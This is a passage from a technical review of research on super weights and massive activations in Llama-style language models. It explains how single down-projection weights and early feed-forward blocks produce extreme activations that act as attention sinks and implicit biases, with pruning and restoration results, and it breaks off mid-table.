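# Super weights and massive activations in language models: one mechanism or two?

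## What super weights and massive activations are

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. As it runs, it also computes many temporary numbers, called activations, which vary with the text.

A super weight is a single weight whose removal makes the model's quality collapse. A massive activation is an activation whose magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median of the values around it. In some models, removing a handful of massive activations also ruins the model. In several openly available models, the super weight is in the matrix whose output first contains the massive activation. Showing that the two are part of one mechanism is harder than this connection suggests.

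Engineers first ran into such extreme values while compressing models. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory but allows only 256 distinct levels. One enormous value stretches the range those levels must cover, so many ordinary values round to zero.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

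A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. In LLaMA2-7B, a second-generation Llama model with about 7 billion weights, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B, and each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

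h′ = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is a token's vector before the block, F is the block's computation and h′ is the vector afterwards. This running vector is called the residual stream. A channel is one coordinate of the vector, the same one for every token, and a hidden state is the whole array at a given depth, with one row per token. Because blocks only add to the stream, a large number that one block puts into a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

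The "norm" in the formula is root mean square normalisation, or RMSNorm. It rescales a vector to a standard size:

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. (A set of trained scale factors follows, which one can fold into the next matrix.) The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out unchanged. The vector (1000, 1, 1, 1) comes out as roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002), so a single huge coordinate shrinks all the others. Normalisation affects only the copy that enters the block; the residual stream keeps its original numbers.

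Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the block computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one, multiplies each value vector by its share, and adds up the results. A layer does this many times in parallel, in separate attention heads. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

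The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In Llama-style models it has a gate:

x = SiLU(W_gate · n) ⊙ (W_up · n), F = W_down · x

with n the normalised vector. The gate projection and the up projection are matrices that each turn n into a longer vector, typically three or four times as long. SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and nearly leaves large positive ones alone. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The down projection then brings the product x back to the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 and some other models have a plainer block with no gate.

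Each entry of x is an intermediate neuron. For a single channel j, the down projection amounts to

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ xₖ

so one weight Wⱼₖ connects one intermediate neuron, k, to one channel, j. It does so at every token of the text.

After the last layer, one more normalisation and a final matrix turn each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

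### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found the phenomenon by feeding short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and plotting the magnitude of every value in a hidden state from the middle of the network. (Mingjie Sun, the first author, is not the Shangwen Sun of the 2026 paper.) At most four of the roughly 40,000 values spiked. The spikes were in two channels, 1415 and 2533, and at two tokens, the first one and the first full stop or line break. The pattern held on texts of 4,096 tokens. The size of the spikes also hardly depends on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0.

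They proposed a definition which they themselves call loose. An activation counts as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and "at least or around" 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. These are the largest values they measured in one hidden state of each of three models:

| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622.0 | 1,547.0 | 802.0 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 0.2 |
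| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264.0 | 781.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100.0 | 5,296.0 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 13,000 times the median and the fourth largest is about 2,400 times. The fifth, 156.9, meets the first condition but is only about 785 times the median, so Sun and colleagues do not count it. This is a close call because the published median has only one decimal place, and the true ratio could be anywhere between about 630 and 1,050. The cutoff is clearer in LLaMA2-13B, where the values drop directly from 781 to 51.

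Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, turned the definition into a strict test for a whole model, which requires the largest magnitude to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how, during training, this ratio can keep rising while the large value shrinks, because the median shrinks faster.

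This test measures only the size of an activation, not how much the model depends on it. Setting the four values to zero is catastrophic for LLaMA2-7B, but Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations barely changes the scores of some models, including Gemma-3-12B.

Massive activations are easily confused with outlier features, which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described earlier in *LLM.int8()*. They found that existing methods for running large models in 8-bit arithmetic broke down at around 6.7 billion parameters, and they attributed the failure to these features. An outlier feature is an entire channel in which values of magnitude 6 or more appear in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In models of 6.7 billion parameters, such values affected about 75% of token positions, and a single sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000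 of them, all in six channels.

A massive activation is a single number at one token, and it is far larger than 6. Using nearly the same criteria as Dettmers and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a channel with massive activations. The two also seem to have different origins. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) found that massive activations first appeared in the feed-forward block, whereas outliers that fill a whole channel first appeared at the normalisation step.

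The distinction between outlier features and massive activations is probably less clear in some models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes channels in GPT2-Medium that are large at all token positions, with the most extreme values at the first token. Such a channel could contain both an outlier feature and a massive activation.

### Super weights

Earlier work had shown that a small share of unusually large weights is essential to a model's quality. That share can be as low as 0.01%, which is still hundreds of thousands of weights in a model with billions. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified a single essential weight in Llama-7B. Setting it to zero made the model produce gibberish, while zeroing 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger, lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points.

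So a super weight is defined by the effect of removing it, and size is a poor guide to which weights qualify. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) selected weights by magnitude in five models that Yu and colleagues had not covered, and found that zeroing them had no measurable effect.

The super weight of Llama-7B is at row 3968, column 7003 of the down projection in layer 2 (counting from zero), so it connects intermediate neuron 7003 to channel 3968. A massive activation appears in channel 3968 at the output of that layer. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation, their term for a massive activation produced by a super weight. This term implies that the weight causes the activation, which requires separate evidence.

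Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has six. All of these weights are in down projections. The paper places them "always in an early layer", but its directory of coordinates includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. Apple, where most of the authors worked, says "typically" in its plain-language summary, which fits the directory better.

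### Measuring the damage and the repair

Here, pruning a weight means setting it to zero and changing nothing else. Researchers then measure the damage mostly with two scores.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one sixth has a perplexity of 6, the same as if it chose at random among six options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and there is no upper limit. Llama-7B scores 5.67 on WikiText-2 and 7.08 on C4, two standard test datasets.

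Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right without worked examples in the prompt or training for the test. Most of the tests are multiple choice, and the evaluator counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer. Guessing gives about 25% with four options and 50% with two. On Lambada, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, guessing gives close to 0%. Across the seven benchmarks that Yu and colleagues use, guessing would average about 29%.

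Perplexity and accuracy can differ widely in how much damage they show. When Subramanian and colleagues pruned the super weights of OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. To answer correctly, a model only has to rank the right option first, which it can still do fairly often after it has lost the ability to write a sentence.

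Pruning alone cannot show how a weight does its work, since it removes every effect of the weight at once. Restoration is an attempt to separate them. The experimenter prunes the weight, runs the model, and writes the original value of the super activation back into the residual stream at the layer where it first appears. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. This yields scores for three versions of the same model (original, pruned and restored), and from them the recovered fraction:

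recovered fraction = (restored score − pruned score) / (original score − pruned score)

If a model scores 70% originally, 30% after pruning and 50% after restoration, then restoration recovers 20 of the 40 points lost, and the recovered fraction is one half. The fraction is 0 if restoration recovers none of the loss, 1 if it recovers all of it, and negative if writing the value back lowers the score further.

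The formula also accepts perplexities, but the result then depends heavily on whether one uses the raw values or their logarithms, so a recovered fraction means little unless one knows which was used. If perplexity is 10 originally, 1,000 after pruning and 100 after restoration, the recovered fraction is 900/990, or about 91%, on the raw values. It is exactly one half on the logarithms, which are what training minimises.

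### One mechanism or two?

The question bundles together several claims, and each could be true or false without the others.

The super weight and the massive activation share a layer and a channel, which suggests that the weight causes the activation, but this is only a correlation. The direct test is to prune the weight and measure how large the activation still is. The weight may cause only part of the activation, because other weights in the same row of the down projection add to the same channel.

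Even if the super weight creates the super activation, not all of the weight's influence may pass through that activation. The weight acts on its channel at every token, whereas the super activation is a single value at a single token. Pruning the weight removes its contribution at every token, but restoring the activation puts back only that one value. If restoration recovered all of the score lost to pruning, the weight's contributions at other tokens would hardly matter for that score. If it recovered less, the weight might also affect the output by a second route, or the method of restoring the value might be flawed.

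The size criterion for massive activations doesn't require them to depend on super weights, and the published coordinates give some reason to doubt that they all do. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in channels 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, but the only super weight in Yu and colleagues' directory for that model feeds channel 2533. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations are in channels 2100 and 4743, and the only super weight in the directory feeds channel 4743. The search may have missed a weight, or the other channel in each model may get its value from many weights of modest size or from one large weight whose removal does little harm. The coordinates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

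## How one weight produces a massive activation

Each number that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream is a sum of thousands of products, each of which is a weight times the value of an intermediate neuron. A massive activation appears when one or a few of those products are far larger than the rest. The super weight is the weight in such a product.

### One large product in a long sum

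Yu and colleagues write the down projection for a whole text at once as Y = XWᵀ, where X and Y have one row per token. The sum for channel j then also has an index i for the token:

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ

where k runs over the intermediate neurons, of which LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 per layer. If neuron k has a very large value at token i, and the weight Wⱼₖ is also large, their product outweighs the other terms and

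Yᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wⱼₖ = 2 and that neuron k has the value 400 at the first token and 0.5 at an ordinary token. The weight then contributes 800 to channel j at the first token and 1 at the ordinary one. If all the other terms add up to 3 at both tokens, channel j receives 803 at the first token and 4 at the ordinary one. Setting the weight to zero leaves 3 at both, so pruning removes nearly the whole value at the first token but only 1 at the ordinary token, and a similarly small amount at every other ordinary token.

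A larger weight can matter much less than a smaller one if its input is small. A weight of 4 on a neuron that never exceeds 0.5 adds at most 2 to its channel. This is probably why Yu and colleagues could zero 7,000 other outlier weights with little harm to the model.

In their measurements of Llama-7B, the input to the down projection in layer 2 already has a large spike, and the approximation above requires one. This differs from their introduction, which describes the super weight as amplifying inputs of ordinary size. A full explanation therefore has to cover the neuron's value as well as the weight.

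### How to find the weight

The approximation also suggests a way to search for super weights. The procedure of Yu and colleagues needs one prompt and no test data:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record, for every layer, the largest magnitude at the input of the down projection and the largest at its output.
2. Find a layer where both values spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, counting from zero.
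3. Read off which neuron has the input spike. This is k, here 7003.
4. Read off which channel has the output spike. This is j, here 3968.
5. Set Wⱼₖ to zero, run the prompt again, and repeat until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

The caption to their plot of the spikes swaps the words "row" and "column"; the output channel is the row.

A super weight is defined by the damage its removal causes, but the search finds weights through activation spikes, so it would miss a weight that produced no spike even if removing it ruined the model. The search also takes the channel j from the activation itself, so any weight it finds must feed a channel with a very large activation. The agreement between the directory and the known massive-activation channels is therefore weak evidence that the two phenomena always go together. The finding that removing a weight chosen this way destroys the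 model's ability to write is more informative.

Except in Phi-3-mini, all the weights the directory lists for a model are in the same row, so they feed the same channel. For example, Llama-13B has two in one layer, both feeding channel 2231. Phi-3-mini's six weights come from only two neurons, neuron 808 in layer 2 and neuron 2723 in layer 4, each of which feeds channels 525, 1113 and 1693.

Several entries are beyond the first few layers. Llama-30B has one in layer 10, and OLMo-7B has four, in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24, all feeding channel 269. This doesn't fit a simple account in which one early weight creates the activation and later layers only carry it forward. The weight in layer 24 might add to the value in channel 269, or it might shrink it by writing a value of the opposite sign. We can't tell which from the coordinates, because they don't include the sign of the weight or of the neuron's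 activation.

### Channels without a listed super weight

The table adds layers and neurons to the mismatch between the directory and the massive-activation channels of Mingjie Sun and colleagues:

| Model | Layer, counting from 0 | Super weight [channel, neuron] | Channels with massive activations | Channel with no listed super weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | [2533, 7890] | 1415 and 2533 | 1415 |
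| LLaMA2-13B | 3 | [4743, 7678] | 2100 and 4743 | 2100 |

The layers agree too. Mingjie Sun and colleagues see the activations first appear in layers 2 and 4, but they count from one.

The unlisted channels are odd, given how the search works. Pruning a weight in row 2533 can't change channel 1415 in the same layer's output, because the down projection computes that channel from row 1415. LLaMA2-7B has four massive values, in two channels at two tokens, so the larger value in channel 1415 must be at least 802, the third largest of the four. A spike of about that size should have survived the first round of the search. A second round should then have found another weight, unless no single product dominates that channel or Yu and colleagues listed only the weights that did the most damage when pruned.

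### Pruning removes three quarters of the activation

When Yu and colleagues pruned the super weight of Llama-7B, the magnitude of the super activation fell by 75%. They conclude that super weights create massive activations.

The test establishes a large causal effect and also measures the product in the formula. Pruning changes nothing before the down projection of layer 2, so neuron 7003 keeps its value. Channel 3968 at the layer's output therefore changes by exactly Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ. If the activation keeps its sign after pruning, this product supplied three quarters of the original activation.

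The remaining quarter came from other weights in row 3968 or from what was already in the residual stream there. Pruning removed more than 99% of the value in the invented example, so the approximation is much less accurate for Llama-7B.

An activation that shrinks by 75% can still be massive. The 75% figure was not measured in LLaMA2-7B, but if pruning had the same effect there, the largest value would fall from 2,622 to about 655, which is still more than 3,000 times the median. Pruning may therefore reduce a model's quality even when the smaller activation still meets the usual definition of massive.

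### The gate and up projections

The large neuron value has its own causes. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the computation for the beginning-of-text token through the early layers of Llama-3-8B. The extreme values were present in the feed-forward block's output before the block added it to the residual stream. They were also present among the intermediate neurons, before the down projection.

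The value of neuron k depends on row k of the gate projection and row k of the up projection. Oh and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons by magnitude at the beginning token and called the weights in the top few neurons' gate and up rows "massive weights". For five neurons in Llama-3-8B, these rows contain 40,960 weights, or about 0.0005% of the model. A super weight, by contrast, is a single entry in the down projection.

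They then set the gate and up rows of the top five neurons to zero. In a separate test, they zeroed all the other gate and up rows in the same layer instead. Each cell below gives the mean perplexity on three datasets and the mean accuracy on five question sets, where guessing would score about 40%.

| Model | Original | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22; 73.0% | 122.74; 39.4% | 20.95; 71.0% |
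| Llama-3-70B | 5.43; 80.1% | 7,707.05; 38.9% | 6.89; 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (8-bit) | 3.61; 81.3% | 1,134.77; 38.1% | 5.81; 76.4% |

The zeroing test overlaps heavily with pruning a super weight, so it is not fully separate evidence that the gate and up projections matter. Zeroing both rows for neuron k sets the neuron, and every product that contains it, to zero at every token. If k is the super weight's neuron, the test removes the super weight's whole contribution along with everything else the neuron does.

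The other test, which left only five neurons working in that layer's feed-forward block, is more informative. Llama-3-8B lost only two points of accuracy. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, a single neuron was enough to bring accuracy close to its original level, while models of 70 billion or more needed about thirty. Perplexity in Llama-3-8B more than doubled, however, so the rest of the block still does something useful. Neither set of scores shows how large the massive activation remained, so the evidence about the activation is indirect.

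Oh and colleagues report that their top neuron is 7890 in LLaMA2-7B, 7678 in LLaMA2-13B, 7310 in Mistral-7B and 808 in Phi-3-mini. For each model, the directory by Yu and colleagues lists a super weight attached to that neuron, in the same layer after allowing for whether layers are counted from zero or one. Oh and colleagues ranked the neurons without looking at the down projection, so this match is stronger evidence than the match between channels.

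The top neuron is also 7310 in Mixtral-8x7B, a related model in which each layer has eight alternative feed-forward blocks. The neuron is in one of these blocks, and at that layer the model routes the beginning token overwhelmingly to that block. Mixtral also has massive activations in channel 2070, the same channel as Mistral-7B's super weight. Two independent training runs are unlikely to produce the same neuron and channel by chance, so the two models probably share some training history.

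### A shared trigger direction

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains why only a few tokens give the neuron such a large value and why several channels spike together. Shangwen Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism in LLaMA2-7B, where the massive activations come from the feed-forward block of the second layer.

Let gₖ and uₖ be row k of the gate and up projections, and let n be the normalised vector that enters the block. At tokens with massive activations, SiLU returns almost exactly the number it receives. Shangwen Sun and colleagues checked this on 1,024 sentences. The neuron's value is then close to a product of two projections of the same vector:

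xₖ ≈ (gₖ · n)(uₖ · n)

For the important neurons, gₖ and uₖ point in nearly the same direction, so a vector that gives a large value for one also gives a large value for the other. In the invented example, the 400 could be 20 × 20 and the 0.5 could be roughly 0.7 × 0.7. A difference of about 28-fold in each projection then becomes an 800-fold difference in the neuron's value.

Putting this into the down projection gives a quadratic expression for channel j:

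yⱼ ≈ nᵀ Uⱼ n, with Uⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ gₖ uₖᵀ

The matrix Uⱼ combines the three projections to describe how channel j depends on the input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared the sizes of these matrices, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared entries, across all channels and feed-forward blocks. The matrices for massive-activation channels were exceptionally large because the down projection had unusually large entries on neurons whose gate and up rows were nearly parallel.

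Only the symmetric part of Uⱼ affects the result. In the massive-activation channels, one eigenvalue of that part is far larger than the others. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector along one of its special directions, called eigenvectors.) With λⱼ for the large eigenvalue and s for its direction, the expression shrinks to

yⱼ ≈ λⱼ (s · n)² = λⱼ d cos²θ

where d is the number of channels and θ is the angle between s and n. The paper prints the last step without the square.

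As an invented example, suppose d = 4,096 and λⱼ = 0.5. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with s receives about 1,659 in channel j, while one with a cosine of 0.05 receives about 5.

The massive-activation channels share nearly the same direction s. A token aligned with s activates all of them at once, and the sizes of their spikes are proportional to their eigenvalues, whatever the text. The published values for LLaMA2-7B fit this well. The largest, 2,622.0, is 1.69 times the second, and the third, 802.0, is 1.68 times the fourth.

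This probably explains the channels without a listed super weight. If neuron 7890 dominates both channels in LLaMA2-7B, then channel 1415 must have its own large weight on that neuron, and the ratio between the two spikes is the ratio between the two weights. In Phi-3-mini, one neuron feeds three channels through three listed weights. Oh and colleagues' success in keeping a single neuron in the smaller models also supports this explanation. One could test it by reading the weight at [1415, 7890] and then pruning it. If the weight is large but removing it does little harm, it would be a cause of a massive activation without being a super weight.

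The evidence for the shared direction comes from inspecting weights and activations, not from altering the direction and checking whether the activation changes. Massive activations do not require a gated block, since Shangwen Sun and colleagues found them in models they had trained without one.

### Why the first token sets it off

A token's vector must align with s before it reaches the amplifying block. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens did so in the first position. Most of the exceptions were rare characters, whose vectors had probably changed little during training.

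The attention block causes this. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself. The block therefore applies the same matrix to that token's vector in every text, and in these models the matrix turns the vector towards s.

Full stops and line breaks move towards s by a different route. In the early layers, the learned scale factors of the normalisation step make these tokens' vectors unusually long, and in many attention heads each token then attends mostly to itself. This puts it in nearly the same situation as a first token, so the same fixed matrices push it towards s.

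However, being first in the text doesn't always give a token a massive activation. In Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues found none at an ordinary first token, but they did find one at the first full stop. When they put the special beginning token in front of the text, the massive activation moved from the full stop to that token. In Llama-3-8B, the beginning token had massive activations even in the middle of a text. The weights thus determine which channels can have massive activations, but the tokens that trigger them differ between models.

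### Normalisation and the feed-forward block together

The derivation above folds RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the gate and up projections. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines those factors separately in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's massive activation emerges in layer 7.

Without the scale factors, every token would leave RMSNorm with the same length, √d. Before layer 7 the first token's normalised vector is about as long as the others, but at layer 7 it is much longer because a larger share of its squared length is in the channels with the largest scale factors. The effect on a neuron is quadratic, so if the factors double the part of n along gₖ and uₖ, the neuron's value roughly quadruples.

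Shi and colleagues also measured how concentrated each vector is within the feed-forward block:

C = Σᵢ (hᵢ² / Σⱼ hⱼ²)²

The measure is 1 if a single coordinate holds the whole vector, and 1/d if the vector is spread evenly over d coordinates. The gap between the first token and the others peaked at layer 7 for all three projections. This is consistent with a few neurons and channels dominating, although the measure can't identify an individual weight.

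Shi and colleagues then removed each component of that layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, the massive activation still appeared and lasted through the network but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, it still emerged in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. They infer that the feed-forward block is the main source of the activation and that normalisation sets its scale.

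The second result fits that conclusion less well than the first. If the activation emerges even without the feed-forward block of layer 7, other parts of the model can produce at least a temporary version of it. Removing a whole component also changes the vector of every token, not only the first, which makes the test imprecise. Still, the experiment shows that the final size depends on more than the down projection, and a super weight's share of the effect could easily differ between models.

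Shi and colleagues' claim about which layer is responsible is better supported. They identify layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B. Shangwen Sun and colleagues also trace the spikes to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, but to layers 4 and 5 in Qwen2.5-7B. So the growth can take two steps, much as Phi-3-mini has super weights in two layers.

### A larger set of weights

If other weights supply part of the activation, a faithful copy of it should need them too. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, have some evidence on this from the down projection that contains LLaMA2-7B's super weight. They approximated the matrix as

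W ≈ S + ABᵀ

Here S is sparse (most of its entries are zero), and ABᵀ is low-rank, meaning it is built from a limited number of simple patterns. The method chooses both so that the layer's output stays close to the original. The result recovered 95% of the original activation magnitude. Most of the weights chosen for S were attached to the same neurons as the super weight and the other outliers.

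This result supports the idea that the important entries cluster on a few neurons, as the work on the gate and up projections would suggest. It doesn't show that the selected weights account for the difference between this 95% and the 75% from the pruning test. The 75% comes from removing a single weight in Llama-7B, while the 95% comes from rebuilding a whole matrix in LLaMA2-7B, where the low-rank part also contributes. The paper also doesn't report how many weights were selected.

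Zagitov and colleagues next tested how many patterns a purely low-rank copy needs to recover the selected weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. Recovering the super weight alone took at least 1,500 of the 4,096 patterns, and recovering the full selected set took nearly all of them. A single large entry adds very little to the combined magnitude of the matrix's 45 million entries, so a copy that keeps only the strongest patterns loses it. In a separate test, light fine-tuning brought the super weight back to within 0.0001 of its original value.

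As a control, Zagitov and colleagues repeated the low-rank analysis on layer 17, which has no known super weight, and the weights that mattered most to the output were again hard to recover. From this, they conclude that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient for restoring the activation. The control supports a more limited claim, that low-rank copies lose important weights in ordinary layers too. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations don't arise in layer 17, so the control can't show how much of a massive activation the super weight would produce alone. The quarter of the activation that remained after pruning in Llama-7B is still more direct evidence that other contributions matter.

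## What the massive activation does in later layers

After a massive activation appears in an early layer, its value stays almost unchanged in the residual stream for most of the remaining layers. Its main known effect in those layers is to make later tokens attend heavily to the token that carries it. In each attention head, this adds nearly the same vector to the output every time.

### The value stays in the residual stream

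Because blocks only add to the residual stream, a massive activation lasts until later blocks cancel it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that middle blocks typically add values to the massive activation's channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activation. Shi and colleagues also report that the token's whole vector changes little from layer to layer once the activation has formed.

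In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 (counting from one) writes the massive activations, which stay nearly constant until layer 30. The feed-forward block of layer 31 then largely cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In all seven Llama and Qwen models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues examined, the cancelling blocks are in the last four layers. OLMo-7B was not one of those models, but its late super weight is probably too early to be part of such a cancellation, because seven more layers follow it.

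In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in other models, the gap in size between the first token's vector and the rest closes near the end of the network mostly because the other tokens' vectors grow. Owen and colleagues found no plateau in several Gemma models, where the massive activations kept growing through the network. They suggest this may be because those models normalise the output of each block as well as its input.

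### Normalisation keeps the ratios and discards the size

A later block receives only the normalised copy of the vector. Before the learned scale factors apply, no coordinate of that copy can exceed √d, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B.

The four largest published activation values for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622.0, 1,547.0, 802.0 and 477.3. Their ratios suggest that the first two belong to the first token and the other two to the full stop. Ignoring signs and the much smaller values in other channels, normalisation turns the first token's pair into 55.1 and 32.5, and the full stop's into 55.0 and 32.7. It also shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 at the first token to 0.004. The two tokens therefore enter the next block as nearly the same vector, although the full stop's raw values are less than a third of the first token's.

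Shangwen Sun and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the cosine similarity between such tokens in LLaMA2-7B. The tokens differed before the block that writes the massive activations, but their similarity was close to 1 afterwards. Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in Phi-2, whose normalisation step also subtracts the mean. The token's original meaning is still in the residual stream, but later blocks can hardly detect it.

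The ratio between massive activations matters more to later blocks than their size. Suppose pruning cut the larger value in LLaMA2-7B by 75%, the reduction that Yu and colleagues measured in Llama-7B, and left the other unchanged. After normalisation, the pair would change from about 55 and 33 to about 25 and 59. If both values shrank by 75%, the normalised pair would hardly change. Pruning one super weight could therefore disturb every later layer even though the activation would still be massive.

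The scale factors applied after normalisation can also be essential. Mingjie Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found an outlier weight in the normalisation step of LLaMA2-13B, and removing it was catastrophic. It is in channel 2100, the massive-activation channel with no listed super weight. If removing this one weight is enough to make the model collapse, it is a super weight by definition, although it acts on the massive activation only after it has formed.

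### Later tokens attend to the same place

Each attention head computes its keys and values by applying fixed matrices to the normalised vectors. Since a token with massive activations has nearly the same normalised vector in every text, its key and value in a given head are nearly constant as well. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually vary along only one or two dimensions. (Their description leaves out the rotation by which Llama models encode a token's position in its queries and keys.)

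Whether a fixed key attracts attention depends on the head's queries. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the token with the fixed key becomes an attention sink. In other heads, the queries are no closer to it, and attention depends on the content of the text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional plots of one head of each kind, which make the geometry plausible but don't show how consistently it holds.

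The timing in LLaMA2-7B fits this account. Massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens carrying them from layer 3 onwards. Averaged over heads, the attention scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while the scores for the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. A modest difference in scores can concentrate attention because each token's share depends on the exponential of its score. If 100 ordinary tokens each score −5 and one token with a massive activation scores 1, that token receives about 80% of the attention.

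In LLaMA2-70B, massive activations appeared at a "2" token inside a copyright date, and that token also attracted a large share of attention, so being first in the text is not the main reason a token attracts attention.

### A nearly constant term in the attention output

To see what this attention contributes, Mingjie Sun and colleagues split a head's output into two parts. With t for the token doing the attending, their formula is

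Attentionₜ = Σ(i ≤ t) pₜᵢ vᵢ = Σ(i ∈ C) pₜᵢ vᵢ + Σ(i ∉ C) pₜᵢ vᵢ

Here pₜᵢ is the share of attention that token t gives to token i, vᵢ is the value vector of token i, and C is the set of tokens on which attention is concentrated. The first sum on the right is the contribution of the tokens in C, and the second is that of the other tokens.

For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum over C was nearly identical for every later token. Within each of layers 3, 15 and 30, it was also very similar across four other prompts. The researchers call this an implicit bias. The sum over C acts much like the bias b in y = Wx + b, a constant that the model adds whatever the input x, although the attention block was not built with such a term.

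The bias term is only approximately constant, because the value vectors are fixed but the attention shares vary from token to token. If one token gives 95% of its attention to C and another gives 90%, the bias term is about 5% smaller for the second token, while the share left for the rest of the text doubles from 5% to 10%. A head can therefore use the sink to control how much it takes from the text while barely changing its bias.

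The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites further evidence for the bias account from *KVSink*, which computed the sum over C at every token and found high cosine similarity within each head. This is weaker support than it seems, because cosine similarity compares only directions. If C contains only one token, the similarity is exactly 1 however much the attention shares vary. The survey also cites *Systematic Outliers*, which describes the extreme attention values as context-dependent scaling factors. That description fits the varying shares better than a strictly constant bias does.

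Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that a model stores a constant bias at the first token because every later token can attend to it, and at full stops because they carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. Sun and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the model needs the massive activations, Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed only those activations, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. That layer is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, counting from one. In one test they set the values to zero, and in the other they replaced each value with its mean over 100 sequences from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

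They measured perplexity on WikiText, C4 and PG-19, a collection of books. They averaged accuracy over five question sets: BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande, which have two options per question, and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which mostly have four. Random guessing would average about 40%.

| Model | Intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
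| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
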